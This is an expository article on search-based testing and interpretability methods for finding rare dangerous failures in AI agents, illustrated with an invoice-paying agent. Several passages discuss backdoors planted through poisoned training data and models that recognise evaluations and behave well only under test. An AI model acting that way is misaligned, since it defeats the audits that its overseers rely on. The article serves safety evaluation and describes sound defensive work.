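# Search-based testing and explanation-based diagnosis for finding dangerous behaviors in AI agents

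## Two ways to look for a dangerous behavior

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages, moving money or, in a robot or a car, turning motors and wheels. Most agents now consist of a large language model, which writes text, and a set of tools that carry out the commands in that text. Before release, developers try the agent on sample tasks and correct what goes wrong. This catches common mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch a dangerous behavior that appears once in a million runs or only outside tests. Two lines of research address that gap. Search-based testing runs the agent repeatedly and uses the result of each run to choose the next. Its methods come from software security and from the validation of aircraft and self-driving cars. Explanation-based diagnosis examines the numbers that the agent's neural network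 computes while the agent works, to establish what the agent is disposed to do and why.

### Terms

The target agent is the system being examined. A specification defines what the agent must not do. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of the specification. Because such a specification forbids an event, one recorded run is enough to prove a violation. The trigger is the condition, in the input or in the agent's surroundings, under which the failure occurs.

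Testers also need a way to decide whether a run was a failure, which they call an oracle. In aviation, the oracle can be a short formula. Corso and colleagues give the rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Failures are rarely so easy to define for agents that act through language, so testers often use a second language model to judge them. Automatic judging can produce many errors. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), it flagged 312 candidate failures, of which people confirmed only 19. False alarms are a bigger problem when real failures are rare. If an oracle wrongly flags one run in a thousand and real failures occur once in a million runs, it will produce about a thousand false alarms for every real failure.

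The failure probability, p, is the chance that a run drawn from a stated distribution of situations is a failure. It means little without that distribution and a fixed definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions, each wider than the last (harmful answers; those plus answers in which the model failed to refuse; those plus gibberish), and calculates a separate probability for each. Randomness can come from the situation or from the language model, which picks each next word partly at random, so the same input can lead to different runs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) hold the input fixed and study only the randomness in the model's choices. Corso and colleagues let only the disturbances from the environment vary.

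Methods also differ in how much of the agent the tester may see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and analyze the outputs. White-box access adds the network's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input), its gradients (which show how the output would shift if those numbers changed) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between.

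The distinction between search and explanation only loosely matches the one between black-box and white-box access. Some search methods use gradients to pick the next input, and Casper and colleagues count these methods among the chief benefits of white-box access. Access to a system's internals also doesn't guarantee that people can understand them. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its workings are too complex to reason about, even when they are open to view, and they include neural networks with millions or billions of weights.

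### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers and gives it access to the company's inbox and bank account. The specification forbids only one action, which is paying an account that does not belong to the supplier named on the invoice. The agent breaks this rule only when three conditions hold at once. First, the invoice is a forgery that gives a fraudster's account as the supplier's new one. Second, the register of suppliers' accounts, which the agent checks before paying, does not respond. Third, the invoice is due that same day.

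Harm occurs only when all three conditions hold. If the register responds, the agent spots the wrong account. If the bill is not yet due, the agent waits until the register is back. If the invoice is genuine, the agent pays without checking, but it pays the right party. Each condition holds for one invoice in 100, independently of the others, so the probability that all three hold is p = 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁶.

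That figure holds for the company's ordinary mail. A fraudster who has worked out the trigger can forge an invoice due today, which leaves only the register to chance, so the failure probability for those invoices is one in 100. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that a shift in the distribution of situations, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, can make catastrophic failures far more common.

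### Four tasks

"Finding" a dangerous behavior can mean any of four tasks, three of which Corso and colleagues formalize. Let x be the whole sequence of events that the agent meets during a run. Falsification is the search for any x that makes the agent violate its specification. A forged invoice that makes the agent misdirect one payment is enough, even if the invoice contains a thousand characters of machine-generated gibberish that no real fraudster would include.

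Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most likely x that ends in failure. It therefore needs a model of how often each situation arises, which testers build from data or expert judgment. In the invoice case, it would return the three-way coincidence rather than the gibberish. Estimating the failure probability means adding up the likelihoods of every x that ends in failure, and the total can be much larger than the likelihood of the most likely failure. If the invoice agent had a hundred other triggers, each with a probability of 10⁻⁷ and none overlapping, the most likely failure would still be the coincidence at 10⁻⁶, but p would be eleven times that. Yang and colleagues make a related point about red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to expose its flaws. They note that an input that elicits a failure does not by itself establish how often the failure occurs.

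The remaining task is to explain why the failure happens. Several mechanisms would lead to the same bad payment, and the record of the failed run is compatible with all of them. The agent may treat the lack of a response from the register as approval. It may detect that the account looks wrong but give the deadline more weight. Or somebody may have tampered with the training data so that the model pays this particular fraudster. The cause matters to the company because the first fault would recur with every other check that can time out, and the second with every other deadline. The third would mean that the model itself is compromised.

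Search-based testing covers the three tasks that Corso and colleagues formalize. To estimate the failure probability, it uses importance sampling and splitting, statistical techniques that produce dangerous cases more often than they would naturally arise and then correct for the difference. It is less able to explain failures. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a thesis, notes that black-box sampling supplies examples of failures without a high-level description of them, and proposes a program that evolves logical formulas describing the disturbances that lead to failure. For the invoice agent, such a formula might read "forged, register silent, due today". This describes the trigger well and would help the company write a rule against it, but it does not identify which of the three mechanisms above is responsible.

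Explanation-based diagnosis is meant to show why an agent behaves dangerously. It is also meant to detect a disposition to fail before any failure has occurred, a kind of finding that the formal list does not cover. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods are most needed for identifying intentions that do not show in a model's outputs and for verifying that a model lacks some capability. They point out that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent.

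### How many clean runs are enough

The simplest way to test the invoice agent is to run it on a random sample of ordinary invoices and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small. So after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations.

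The company therefore needs about 3 million clean runs to bound p at 10⁻⁶. A test of 10,000 invoices has only a 1% chance of triggering the failure, and if every run is clean, the company can only bound p at 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. A test of a million invoices would still miss the failure 37% of the time.

Measuring a failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it, because one needs failures to count. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock put the number at about 96 failures for an estimate within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence. The invoice agent would need about 96 million runs to produce that many. Kalra and Paddock were studying self-driving cars, which would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match the fatality rate of American drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving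 day and night at 25 miles an hour.

Software is easier to test in bulk than cars. At ten cents a run, testing 3 million invoices would cost $300,000, which a bank might pay. Establishing a bound of one in a billion would cost $300 million. The bound also stops applying when the model changes. Barez and colleagues note that if a model keeps learning after deployment, its test results describe an earlier version. The 3/n rule also assumes that the test invoices come from the same distribution as the real ones, which is hard to guarantee when some senders are fraudsters.

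Rates this low matter because the expected number of failures is p multiplied by the number of runs, which can be very large. A company that receives 1,000 invoices a day would wait about 2.7 years, on average, for its first misdirected payment, but a vendor that sold the agent to 1,000 such companies would see about one every day. OpenAI (2025) reported that users sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure occurs about 2,500 times a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation as motivation. The message count is probably higher now, because OpenAI had just over half a billion users when it gave that figure and passed one billion in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Chat messages seldom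 move money, so these failures need not all be disasters. But *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behavior developers never observed is likely to become prominent after release.

### Rarity, concealment and explanation

Advocates of search accept this arithmetic and conclude that testers should stop choosing tests at random, since a tester would learn nothing from nearly all of a million random invoices. If the agent's log shows that it skipped a check, a search program can keep the invoice that caused this and vary it to assemble the trigger piece by piece. *VeriGrey* (2026), a method for testing language-model agents, relies on such feedback to steer tests toward "infrequent but dangerous scenarios" before deployment. Advocates of search also trust behavior as evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box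 audits work whatever the system's inner design and that their results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that practically all useful safety assessments are currently behavioral, because nobody understands model internals well enough to base a rigorous evaluation on them.

The claim of faithfulness is sound for the inputs the auditor tried, provided the agent does not behave differently under audit. Advocates of explanation base their case on these two conditions. Casper and colleagues argue that there are so many possible inputs that testers must guess which ones are relevant, and that the guesses miss failures such as backdoors, which are triggers deliberately planted in a model. Barez and colleagues add that two models with identical outputs may compute them quite differently, one by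 a sound method and the other by a shortcut that breaks in unfamiliar conditions. They also argue that a model may recognize an evaluation and behave well only until it ends. On this view, auditors should examine the mechanism because the agent still relies on it in every situation the tests left out. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that analyses of mechanism are expensive and often incomplete, and that most methods for tracing a computation account for one generated token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, whereas an agent's failure may unfold over a long series of actions. They recommend such analysis as a complement to behavioral testing.

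The two camps disagree about rarity, concealment and explanation. On rarity, they disagree about whether a guided search would reach a one-in-a-million trigger sooner than inspecting the network would reveal the fault behind it. The answer depends largely on whether anything observable changes as the search gets closer to the trigger. If nothing changes until all three invoice conditions coincide, the search has nothing to guide it and does no better than random sampling.

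In theory, concealment is a bigger problem for search than for explanation-based diagnosis. An agent that can tell a test from real work may pass 3 million tests and then behave dangerously in real work, because the 3/n bound covers only its behavior under test. Experiments must determine whether the network's internal states reveal what the agent conceals in its outputs, and whether testers can build tests that the agent cannot recognize.

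Advocates of search can argue that the company needs to know only the trigger, because it can then block the payment. Advocates of explanation can respond that the same fault may have other triggers, which a rule against this one would not block. That response depends on identifying the fault correctly, and a plausible explanation of a network's internals can be wrong.

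## Fuzzing guided by coverage

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of automatically altered inputs and watching for failures. It is one of the most productive techniques in software security. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had been running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in open-source projects.

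The simplest fuzzers alter inputs blindly. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input exercised and uses that record to choose which inputs to alter next. Researchers now apply the same idea to AI agents, where much of the difficulty is deciding what should count as a "part" of an agent.

### The loop

A tester starts the fuzzer with a few valid inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random (for example, by flipping a few bits or repeating a passage) and runs the program on the result. Extra code in the program records which branches the run took, where a branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision point. The oracle checks for a failure, which in ordinary software usually means a crash. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, the fuzzer adds the changed input to its seeds. Otherwise it discards the input.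 It then picks another seed and repeats the process.

The two fuzzers that Böhme and Falk studied, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, differ in what they treat as new. AFL keeps an input that takes a new branch, or that takes a familiar branch sufficiently more often than before. LibFuzzer keeps any input that produces a new combination of a branch and the number of times a run takes it. Most of the inputs that either fuzzer keeps are harmless, but they are useful because a bug can often be reached only by passing several decision points, and an input that has passed the first is a better starting point for passing the second than a fresh input.

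### Three hundred runs or a million

The invoice agent shows how many runs this can save. Its trigger combines a silent register, a bill due that day and a forged invoice, each with a one-in-100 chance. Suppose a tester builds a simulated inbox, register and bank, so that no real money moves, and lets a fuzzer vary all three conditions. Blind sampling would need a million runs on average to produce all three together.

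Now suppose the fuzzer reads the agent's log after each run and keeps any invoice that produces a new kind of entry, and that each mutation preserves whatever produced that entry and redraws the rest with the usual probabilities. After about 100 runs, the register fails to respond and the log records its first timeout. The fuzzer keeps that case and varies it. About 100 variants later, one has a bill due the same day, and the log records its first payment without a completed account check. The payment goes to the right supplier, so this is not yet a failure, but the fuzzer keeps the case. After about 100 variants of that one, an invoice carries a fraudster's account number, the agent pays it, and the oracle reports a failure.

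With feedback at every step, the expected number of runs is 100 + 100 + 100, or 300, instead of 100 × 100 × 100, or one million. At ten cents a run, the search costs $30 instead of $100,000. A real search would take somewhat longer because mutations would sometimes undo a condition that already held.

The saving depends on what the fuzzer records. If it records only which branches run in the ordinary software around the language model, the first step still registers, because that software has a branch for handling timeouts. But the decision to pay without a check happens inside the language model, and the surrounding code executes the same lines as for any other payment. When the bill is due today, the fuzzer therefore records nothing new and discards the case. The due date and the forgery must then occur in the same run, which takes 100 × 100 runs on top of the first 100, or 10,100 in all.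 If the fuzzer recorded no partial progress, it would discard every near miss and need a million runs again.

The quick success does not change the probability of failure on the company's ordinary mail, because the fuzzer created a situation that almost never occurs in that mail.

### What each further bug costs

A fuzzer finds the easy bugs first, and Böhme and Falk measured how quickly the computing power needed to find more bugs rises after that. They ran AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate what more machines would achieve, they took the records of real campaigns and divided every timestamp by two, four, eight and so on, as though more machines had generated the same inputs faster. This assumes that the machines lose no time coordinating, so it understates the computing power needed.

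Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the original time required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor for each additional bug. A linear fit of the number of additional bugs against the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97% of the variation. Coverage followed the same pattern, though the fit was looser for some of the programs tested with AFL.

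Such a law can arise in a simple model. Suppose an agent has one failure that occurs once in 10 runs, another that occurs once in 100, another once in 1,000, and so on. A thousand random runs will probably expose the first three. Exposing the fourth takes about ten thousand runs, and the fifth about a hundred thousand. Each tenfold increase in runs exposes one more failure. Real bugs are less evenly spaced, but the result will look similar if their probabilities span many orders of magnitude.

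This matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because agents are slow. Böhme and Falk's largest set of programs included only those that ran more than 1,000 times a second, so a million runs would take less than 17 minutes. An agent that needed a minute per invoice would take almost two years to process a million invoices on one machine. Testers of agents therefore often work with a few thousand runs, and if the same law holds for agents, doubling that number helps little. Better feedback can help much more, as the difference between 300 runs and a million suggests.

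The law is reassuring for developers. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google increases its machines a hundredfold, to 2.5 million, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most five more. But the law holds only for a fixed fuzzer. An attacker who guessed that silent registers cause trouble would start much closer to the invoice agent's failure and need far fewer runs than the developer did.

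### How much risk remains when testing stops

Fuzzing campaigns usually end with some bugs still undiscovered. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input triggers a bug that testing has not yet found. Testers can't measure this probability directly without already knowing the undiscovered bugs, so they estimate an upper bound from coverage.

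The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed. It relies on elements that have appeared exactly once, where an element may be a block of code or, for an agent, a kind of log entry. If many elements have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all. The estimate is

U = (number of elements seen exactly once) / (number of runs).

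If four kinds of log entry have each appeared exactly once after 10,000 invoices, U is 4 in 10,000. U estimates the average number of new elements the next run will reach. That average is at least the probability of reaching any new element, which is at least the probability of triggering a new bug, provided the bug counts as an element. U should therefore tend to overestimate the probability of a new bug.

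It can be far off. Lee and Böhme give the example of a program with a long, rarely visited section of code. After 99 runs, four blocks have appeared exactly once, so U is 0.04. The hundredth run enters the long section and passes through about a thousand blocks for the first time. U jumps to 10.21, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The estimate fails because the blocks are not independent, since a run that reaches the first of them must pass through many of the others.

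Their correction counts runs instead of blocks. It takes the number of runs that reached at least one block no other run reached, and divides it by the total number of runs, n. In the example, three of the 100 runs did so, which makes the estimate 0.03. A single unusual run can't raise the estimate by more than 1/n. Lee and Böhme tested this on eight widely used programs with coverage guidance switched off, and the median error was one-fifth that of the Good-Turing estimate. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. A tester waiting for that point would have stopped after 7.2 minutes using the corrected estimate and after almost six hours using the Good-Turing estimate.

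Both methods estimate the chance of finding something new, but most new code contains no bug. In four programs where fuzzing found bugs, the corrected estimate exceeded the actual risk by a factor of roughly 40 to 350. A tester who samples at random and trusts the oracle can usually get a tighter bound from the 3/n rule. After a day of fuzzing the font library FreeType, for example, 59 runs contained an element seen nowhere else, so the corrected estimate was 59/n, about 20 times as large as 3/n. Counting such runs is more useful for judging whether testing is still finding new behavior, which matters when the oracle may be missing failures.

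Coverage guidance makes the estimate harder because both formulas assume that every run comes from the same distribution, and a guided fuzzer changes the distribution whenever it keeps a new seed. Lee and Böhme adapted their correction to this case, but its estimates were about 33 times too high on average. An older method that uses only the most recent runs gave estimates more than 2,000 times too low, which is worse because a tester could conclude that a dangerous program is safe. Even a perfect estimate would apply to the next invoice the fuzzer generates, not the next one the company receives. Coverage-guided fuzzing is good at falsification, but it is not a good way to establish a failure probability on its own.

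### Neuron coverage

Branches are a poor measure of progress inside a neural network. A language model performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions whether it is approving a payment or refusing one, so a single test can exercise almost all of its code. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute in a testing tool called DeepXplore. They counted neurons, the network's individual computing units, each of which outputs a number. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input, so

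neuron coverage = (number of neurons above the threshold on at least one test) / (total number of neurons).

A neuron that has never been active is like a line of code that has never run. Later researchers refined the measure. One version divides each neuron's output range into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. Another, called boundary coverage, counts the neurons whose outputs the tests push outside the range seen on the training data.

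A line of code that no test has run may contain a bug that those tests could not have revealed. A network's behavior, however, depends on many neurons acting together, so tests may activate each neuron without ever producing the dangerous combination. Researchers also disagree about how far a single neuron corresponds to a recognizable concept. Experiments are needed to determine whether neuron coverage helps in practice.

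Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven such measures on language models that are old and small by current standards, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The first difficulty was that, at a low threshold, 5,000 ordinary texts already covered every neuron in BERT, so further tests could add nothing. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowered coverage to 83% and made differences visible again.

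In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues tested whether inputs that cause errors raise coverage more than inputs that are merely new. They made two altered versions of each text that a model handled correctly. One had a small change that didn't affect the model's answer, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other had a similar change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". Both versions raised coverage on most measures, but the erroneous inputs raised it by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones (the results section also gives this difference as 0.28%). Nearly all of the increase came from adding new text, so coverage would have given a tester almost no sign that the model had begun to make mistakes.

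Coverage tracked diversity in most comparisons. It was higher for a set of varied texts than for sets built from slight alterations of a small sample in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. It also correctly distinguished sets with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33 comparisons. Coverage is therefore a reasonable check on whether a test suite is too narrow. For example, a company could use it to detect that all its test invoices look alike, though simpler measures of variety might work as well with less computation.

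Coverage can also guide the search, which is closer to what a fuzzer needs. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 inputs by random mutation and 10,000 with each kind of guidance, and counted how many made the model give a wrong answer:

| Guidance | Erroneous inputs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Upper-boundary coverage only | 1,801 |
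| All three together | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56% and the introduction as 3.35%. The counts match the first figure if it means percentage points (20.45% minus 15.89%). Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight, but it is about 29% more errors for the same number of inputs. DeepXplore's original measure contributed almost none of this, adding 15 errors on its own. The two boundary measures did better, perhaps because they track activity outside the range of the training data rather than any activity.

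These errors were wrong labels on news articles, sentences and pairs of questions, so they were functional failures rather than dangerous ones. They were also common enough that random mutation succeeded one time in six. A search method therefore had no need to assemble a rare trigger step by step, which is what coverage guidance does best in ordinary software. The experiment gives little support to neuron coverage as a way to find dangerous behavior, but it does not test whether coverage helps find one-in-a-million failures.

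### Covering what an agent does

A tester can also count an agent's tool calls, its messages to other agents, its changes to files and accounts, and the facts it retrieves from memory. Much of this appears in logs, which the tester can read without inspecting the neural network's internals. Several research groups have built fuzzers that use these records.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer for applications in which several language-model agents divide up a task. First, a language model reads the application's source code and lists the tasks each agent may perform and the orders in which the agents may take turns. The fuzzer tries to cover both lists. When a run reaches a new item, the fuzzer becomes more likely to reuse that run's seed and kind of mutation. The mutations change which language model an agent uses, how random its word choices are, and the order in which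 the agents start. They don't change the user's task, because a different task would require a different specification. When time runs out, one language model compares the logs with the specification to find failures, and a second reviews its findings.

Hui and colleagues applied FLARE to 16 small open-source applications and found 61 failures, of which 56 were specific to agents and five were ordinary crashes. The paper's introduction gives 61 agent-specific failures plus five crashes, which counts the crashes twice. Of the agent-specific failures, 25 were tasks done wrongly, 16 were faulty uses of tools, 11 were failures to stop at the right time and four were agents acting out of order. In one case, an agent that was supposed to analyze property listings in Rome analyzed listings in Milan instead. In another, the agent directing a video's production could not end the job because the application's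 settings forbade any agent to speak twice in a row.

All of these are functional failures, though some could be costly in the wrong setting. For example, a payment agent that repeats a completed task might pay a bill twice. FLARE takes its specification from the developers' code, which mostly describes what the agents should do, and FLARE has no list of things they must never do. A tester could supply one, but would also need mutations that put the agent in situations where it might break those rules. FLARE keeps the user's task fixed while mutating, so it would not turn a genuine invoice into a forged one. Methods that search over whole scenarios try to create situations like this, where the agent might break the rules.

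The experiment also doesn't show how much coverage contributed. FLARE covered 96.9% of the permitted orders of turns, far more than the other fuzzers, but those fuzzers could detect only crashes. They found two to six crashes each, while FLARE found five. They may also have provoked agent-specific failures that they couldn't detect. A second comparison suggests that the oracle contributed. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro as the model running FLARE, the number of agent-specific failures found rose from 56 to 67, although their comparison table shows lower coverage of both agent tasks and turn orders. They attribute the increase to the newer model's better analysis of the logs.

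VeriGrey uses the sequence of tools that the agent calls as its feedback. This sequence is easy to record and more closely tied to harm than a list of neurons, since an agent usually acts on the world through tools. But tool names alone don't show whether a call failed. The invoice agent normally reads an invoice, queries the register and pays. When the register doesn't respond and the bill is due today, the agent calls the same tools in the same order and pays without an answer. A fuzzer that recorded only the names would miss this step and need about 10,100 runs, as with branches in the surrounding code. If it also recorded whether each call succeeded, the second sequence would be new, and about 300 runs would be enough.

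A more ambitious choice is to cover the states of the environment in which an agent acts. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a fuzzer, ASA-Fuzz, in *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*. They tested it on an ordinary chess program written as a security exercise, and the language-model agents were part of the fuzzer. The agents read the program's source code, chose the position of the pieces as the state to track, and added code to print it after each move. They also wrote mutations based on the rules of chess, such as one that computes a knight's legal moves. ASA-Fuzz keeps each input that leads to a state no earlier input has reached.

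A comparison with AFL++, an improved version of AFL, shows that ordinary code coverage can be misleading. In two hours, AFL++ covered slightly more of the program's code than ASA-Fuzz, about 470 transitions between blocks against 450. But ASA-Fuzz reached more than 100,000 different board positions, 929 times as many as AFL++. Half of ASA-Fuzz's inputs contained at least 25 effective moves, while the median for AFL++ was about three. Yin and colleagues suggest that AFL++ spent its time running the code that rejects invalid moves. A fuzzer for the invoice agent could fail in the same way, by sending thousands of malformed invoices that trigger every error message but never lead to a payment.

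In the chess program, a particular series of legal moves takes a white knight off the edge of the board and overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. In real software, an attacker might use such a flaw to take control of the machine. Yin and colleagues report how many positions each fuzzer reached, but do not report that any fuzzer triggered the flaw. Their result is evidence that language models can choose useful states to track in a small program with clear rules. Choosing them for an agent with access to an inbox and a bank account is harder. If the state included the full text of every email, every run would look new and the fuzzer would keep them all, so the state would not help guide the search.

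The clearest test of whether more coverage means more failures comes from work on agent memory. Many agents store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases in which the stored facts are correct but the agent uses them badly. For instance, a reworded question may retrieve the wrong fact, or an outdated fact may rank above its replacement. The paper's fuzzer, U-Fuzz, rewrites the question or changes what is in memory, then compares the agent's behavior before and after. It keeps a test if it retrieves a memory that no earlier test has retrieved, or if it retrieves previously retrieved memories in a new pattern.

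Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with a fuzzer guided only by the number of memories reached. They gave each fuzzer 8,000 runs on conversations from a benchmark called LoCoMo. With Graphiti, one of the four memory systems they tested, the results were as follows:

| Fuzzer | Memories reached | Distinct failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 27% | 19 |
| Guided by coverage alone | 47% | 30 |
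| U-Fuzz | 46% | 62 |

Coverage guidance found about 60% more failures than random mutation, but U-Fuzz found twice as many again while reaching slightly fewer memories. Reaching a memory once shows only that the agent can retrieve it. The failures often appeared when the fuzzer returned to the same memory with a different question, or after an update. U-Fuzz also works through its list of possible mutations more systematically, so its feedback beyond coverage may not account for the whole difference. However, Meng and colleagues removed parts of that feedback one at a time and concluded that the signals other than coverage helped U-Fuzz keep finding distinct behavior among memories it had already reached.

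The failures were again functional: missing, outdated or unsupported answers to questions about past conversations. They were not especially rare either, occurring at least once in every 130 runs on Graphiti. Similar faults could be dangerous in an agent with more power. For example, the invoice agent might keep suppliers' account numbers in memory. If the company deleted a number because it belonged to a fraudster, but the agent still retrieved it, the agent could send money to that account. U-Fuzz tests for this kind of fault by deleting a fact and checking whether the agent still uses it.

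Meng and colleagues also ran U-Fuzz with the retrieved memories hidden, so it could judge novelty only from the agent's final responses. Using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it still found more failures than random mutation or a language model choosing tests without feedback. But the testers could no longer tell whether the agent had retrieved the wrong memory or misused the right one.

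## Falsification methods from autonomous driving

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any run that does something new, even if the new behavior is no closer to causing harm. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars can usually do better because they can measure how close each run came to an accident. They use that measurement to find failures, identify the most likely ones, and estimate how often failures would occur in real traffic.

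### A simulator, a traffic model and a rule

To search for cases where a car approaching a crosswalk hits a crossing pedestrian, a tester needs a simulator of the scene, a model of how likely each disturbance is, and a specification, which here is that the car must not hit the pedestrian. A disturbance is anything outside the car's software that the tester can vary, such as the pedestrian's movements or sensor noise. Corso and colleagues write the simulator as a function f that turns a sequence of disturbances x into a sequence of states, s = f(x), and write p(x) for the likelihood of x in the real environment.

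Even this small scene has too many variations to test them all. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) simulate such a crossing for up to 50 time steps and set six numbers at each step, so a run can involve 300 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁹⁰ possible runs.

### Scoring a near miss

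Testers often write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its formulas combine simple conditions with words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually". A formula is either true or false of a given run, but testers can also compute its robustness, a number that measures how far the run was from violating it. The rules are short:

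| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 | the value of d |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A during the run |
| eventually A | the largest value of A during the run |

Take the earlier rule for two aircraft. It holds at a given moment if they are at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically, and it must hold at every moment, so the robustness is

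ρ = the minimum over time of max(horizontal separation − 500, vertical separation − 100).

If the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically at the worst moment, ρ is max(200, −40) = 200. If they are 520 and 60 feet apart, ρ is 20. If they are 480 and 90 feet apart, ρ is −10, and a negative value means the run broke the rule.

A search needs this kind of graded score because every safe run gets the same pass verdict. Suppose a simulated car misses a pedestrian by three meters, and a slight change to the scenario reduces the gap to two and a half. Both runs pass, but the second is a better place to continue the search. For collisions, testers often use this miss distance as the score.

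A search that only accepts lower scores can get stuck on a run that scores well but doesn't lead toward a failure. For example, a pedestrian might walk up to a car that has already stopped, which makes the miss distance tiny without bringing a crash any closer. Search methods therefore sometimes accept a worse run to escape. Simulated annealing, for example, changes the current run at random and moves to the new one if its score is lower. If the score is higher by Δ, it still moves with probability exp(−βΔ), where the tester sets β. Other methods start from a collision and work backward through the states that could have led to it. Corso and colleagues report that this improved the search for rare failures in an adaptive cruise control system, though it requires a simulator that can start from any state.

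The score can also fail to reflect progress. In the example with a robustness of 200, the aircraft were already too close vertically, and reducing the vertical gap from 60 feet to 20 would not change the score. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with larger values can dominate the robustness. Testers can rescale the quantities if they know the range of each, or score each one separately and let the search program learn which to work on.

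### Adaptive stress testing

A search that uses only miss distance may return a very unlikely accident, such as a pedestrian sprinting back and forth while every sensor malfunctions. This proves that the car can fail but gives an engineer little reason to change it. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems and later applied it to cars.

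The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, which is a model of decisions made one after another. At each step a decision-maker observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In adaptive stress testing the decision-maker is the testing program and its actions are the disturbances. It earns the following reward at each step:

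- 0 if the car has failed;
- −λ if time has run out without a failure, where λ is a large penalty;
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) otherwise, which is the logarithm of the probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ.

The reward uses the logarithm because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The total reward for a run that ends in failure is therefore the log probability of that run, and the program maximizes its reward by causing a crash through the most likely sequence of disturbances. Suppose the car would hit a pedestrian who hesitates twice, with a probability of one in 10 for each hesitation, and would also hit one who suddenly sprints, with a probability of one in 1,000. If everything else about the runs is equally likely, the hesitations contribute 2 × ln(1/10) = −4.6 to the reward and the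 sprint contributes ln(1/1,000) = −6.9, so the program selects the hesitations. The penalty λ has to be larger than the amount a plausible failure subtracts from the reward. Otherwise the program could get a higher reward by letting the pedestrian cross normally.

Koren and Kochenderfer changed the reward to penalize a run without a collision by 100,000 points plus 10,000 for each meter between the car and the pedestrian at the end, so that early attempts that fail to cause a crash still guide the search. They also replaced the log probability with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the average in units of its normal variation. This substitute is imperfect because, if disturbances follow a bell curve, their log probability falls with the square of that distance. The new reward gives a smaller penalty to one disturbance at a distance of 10 than to ten disturbances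 at a distance of 2, although the ten mild ones are far more likely.

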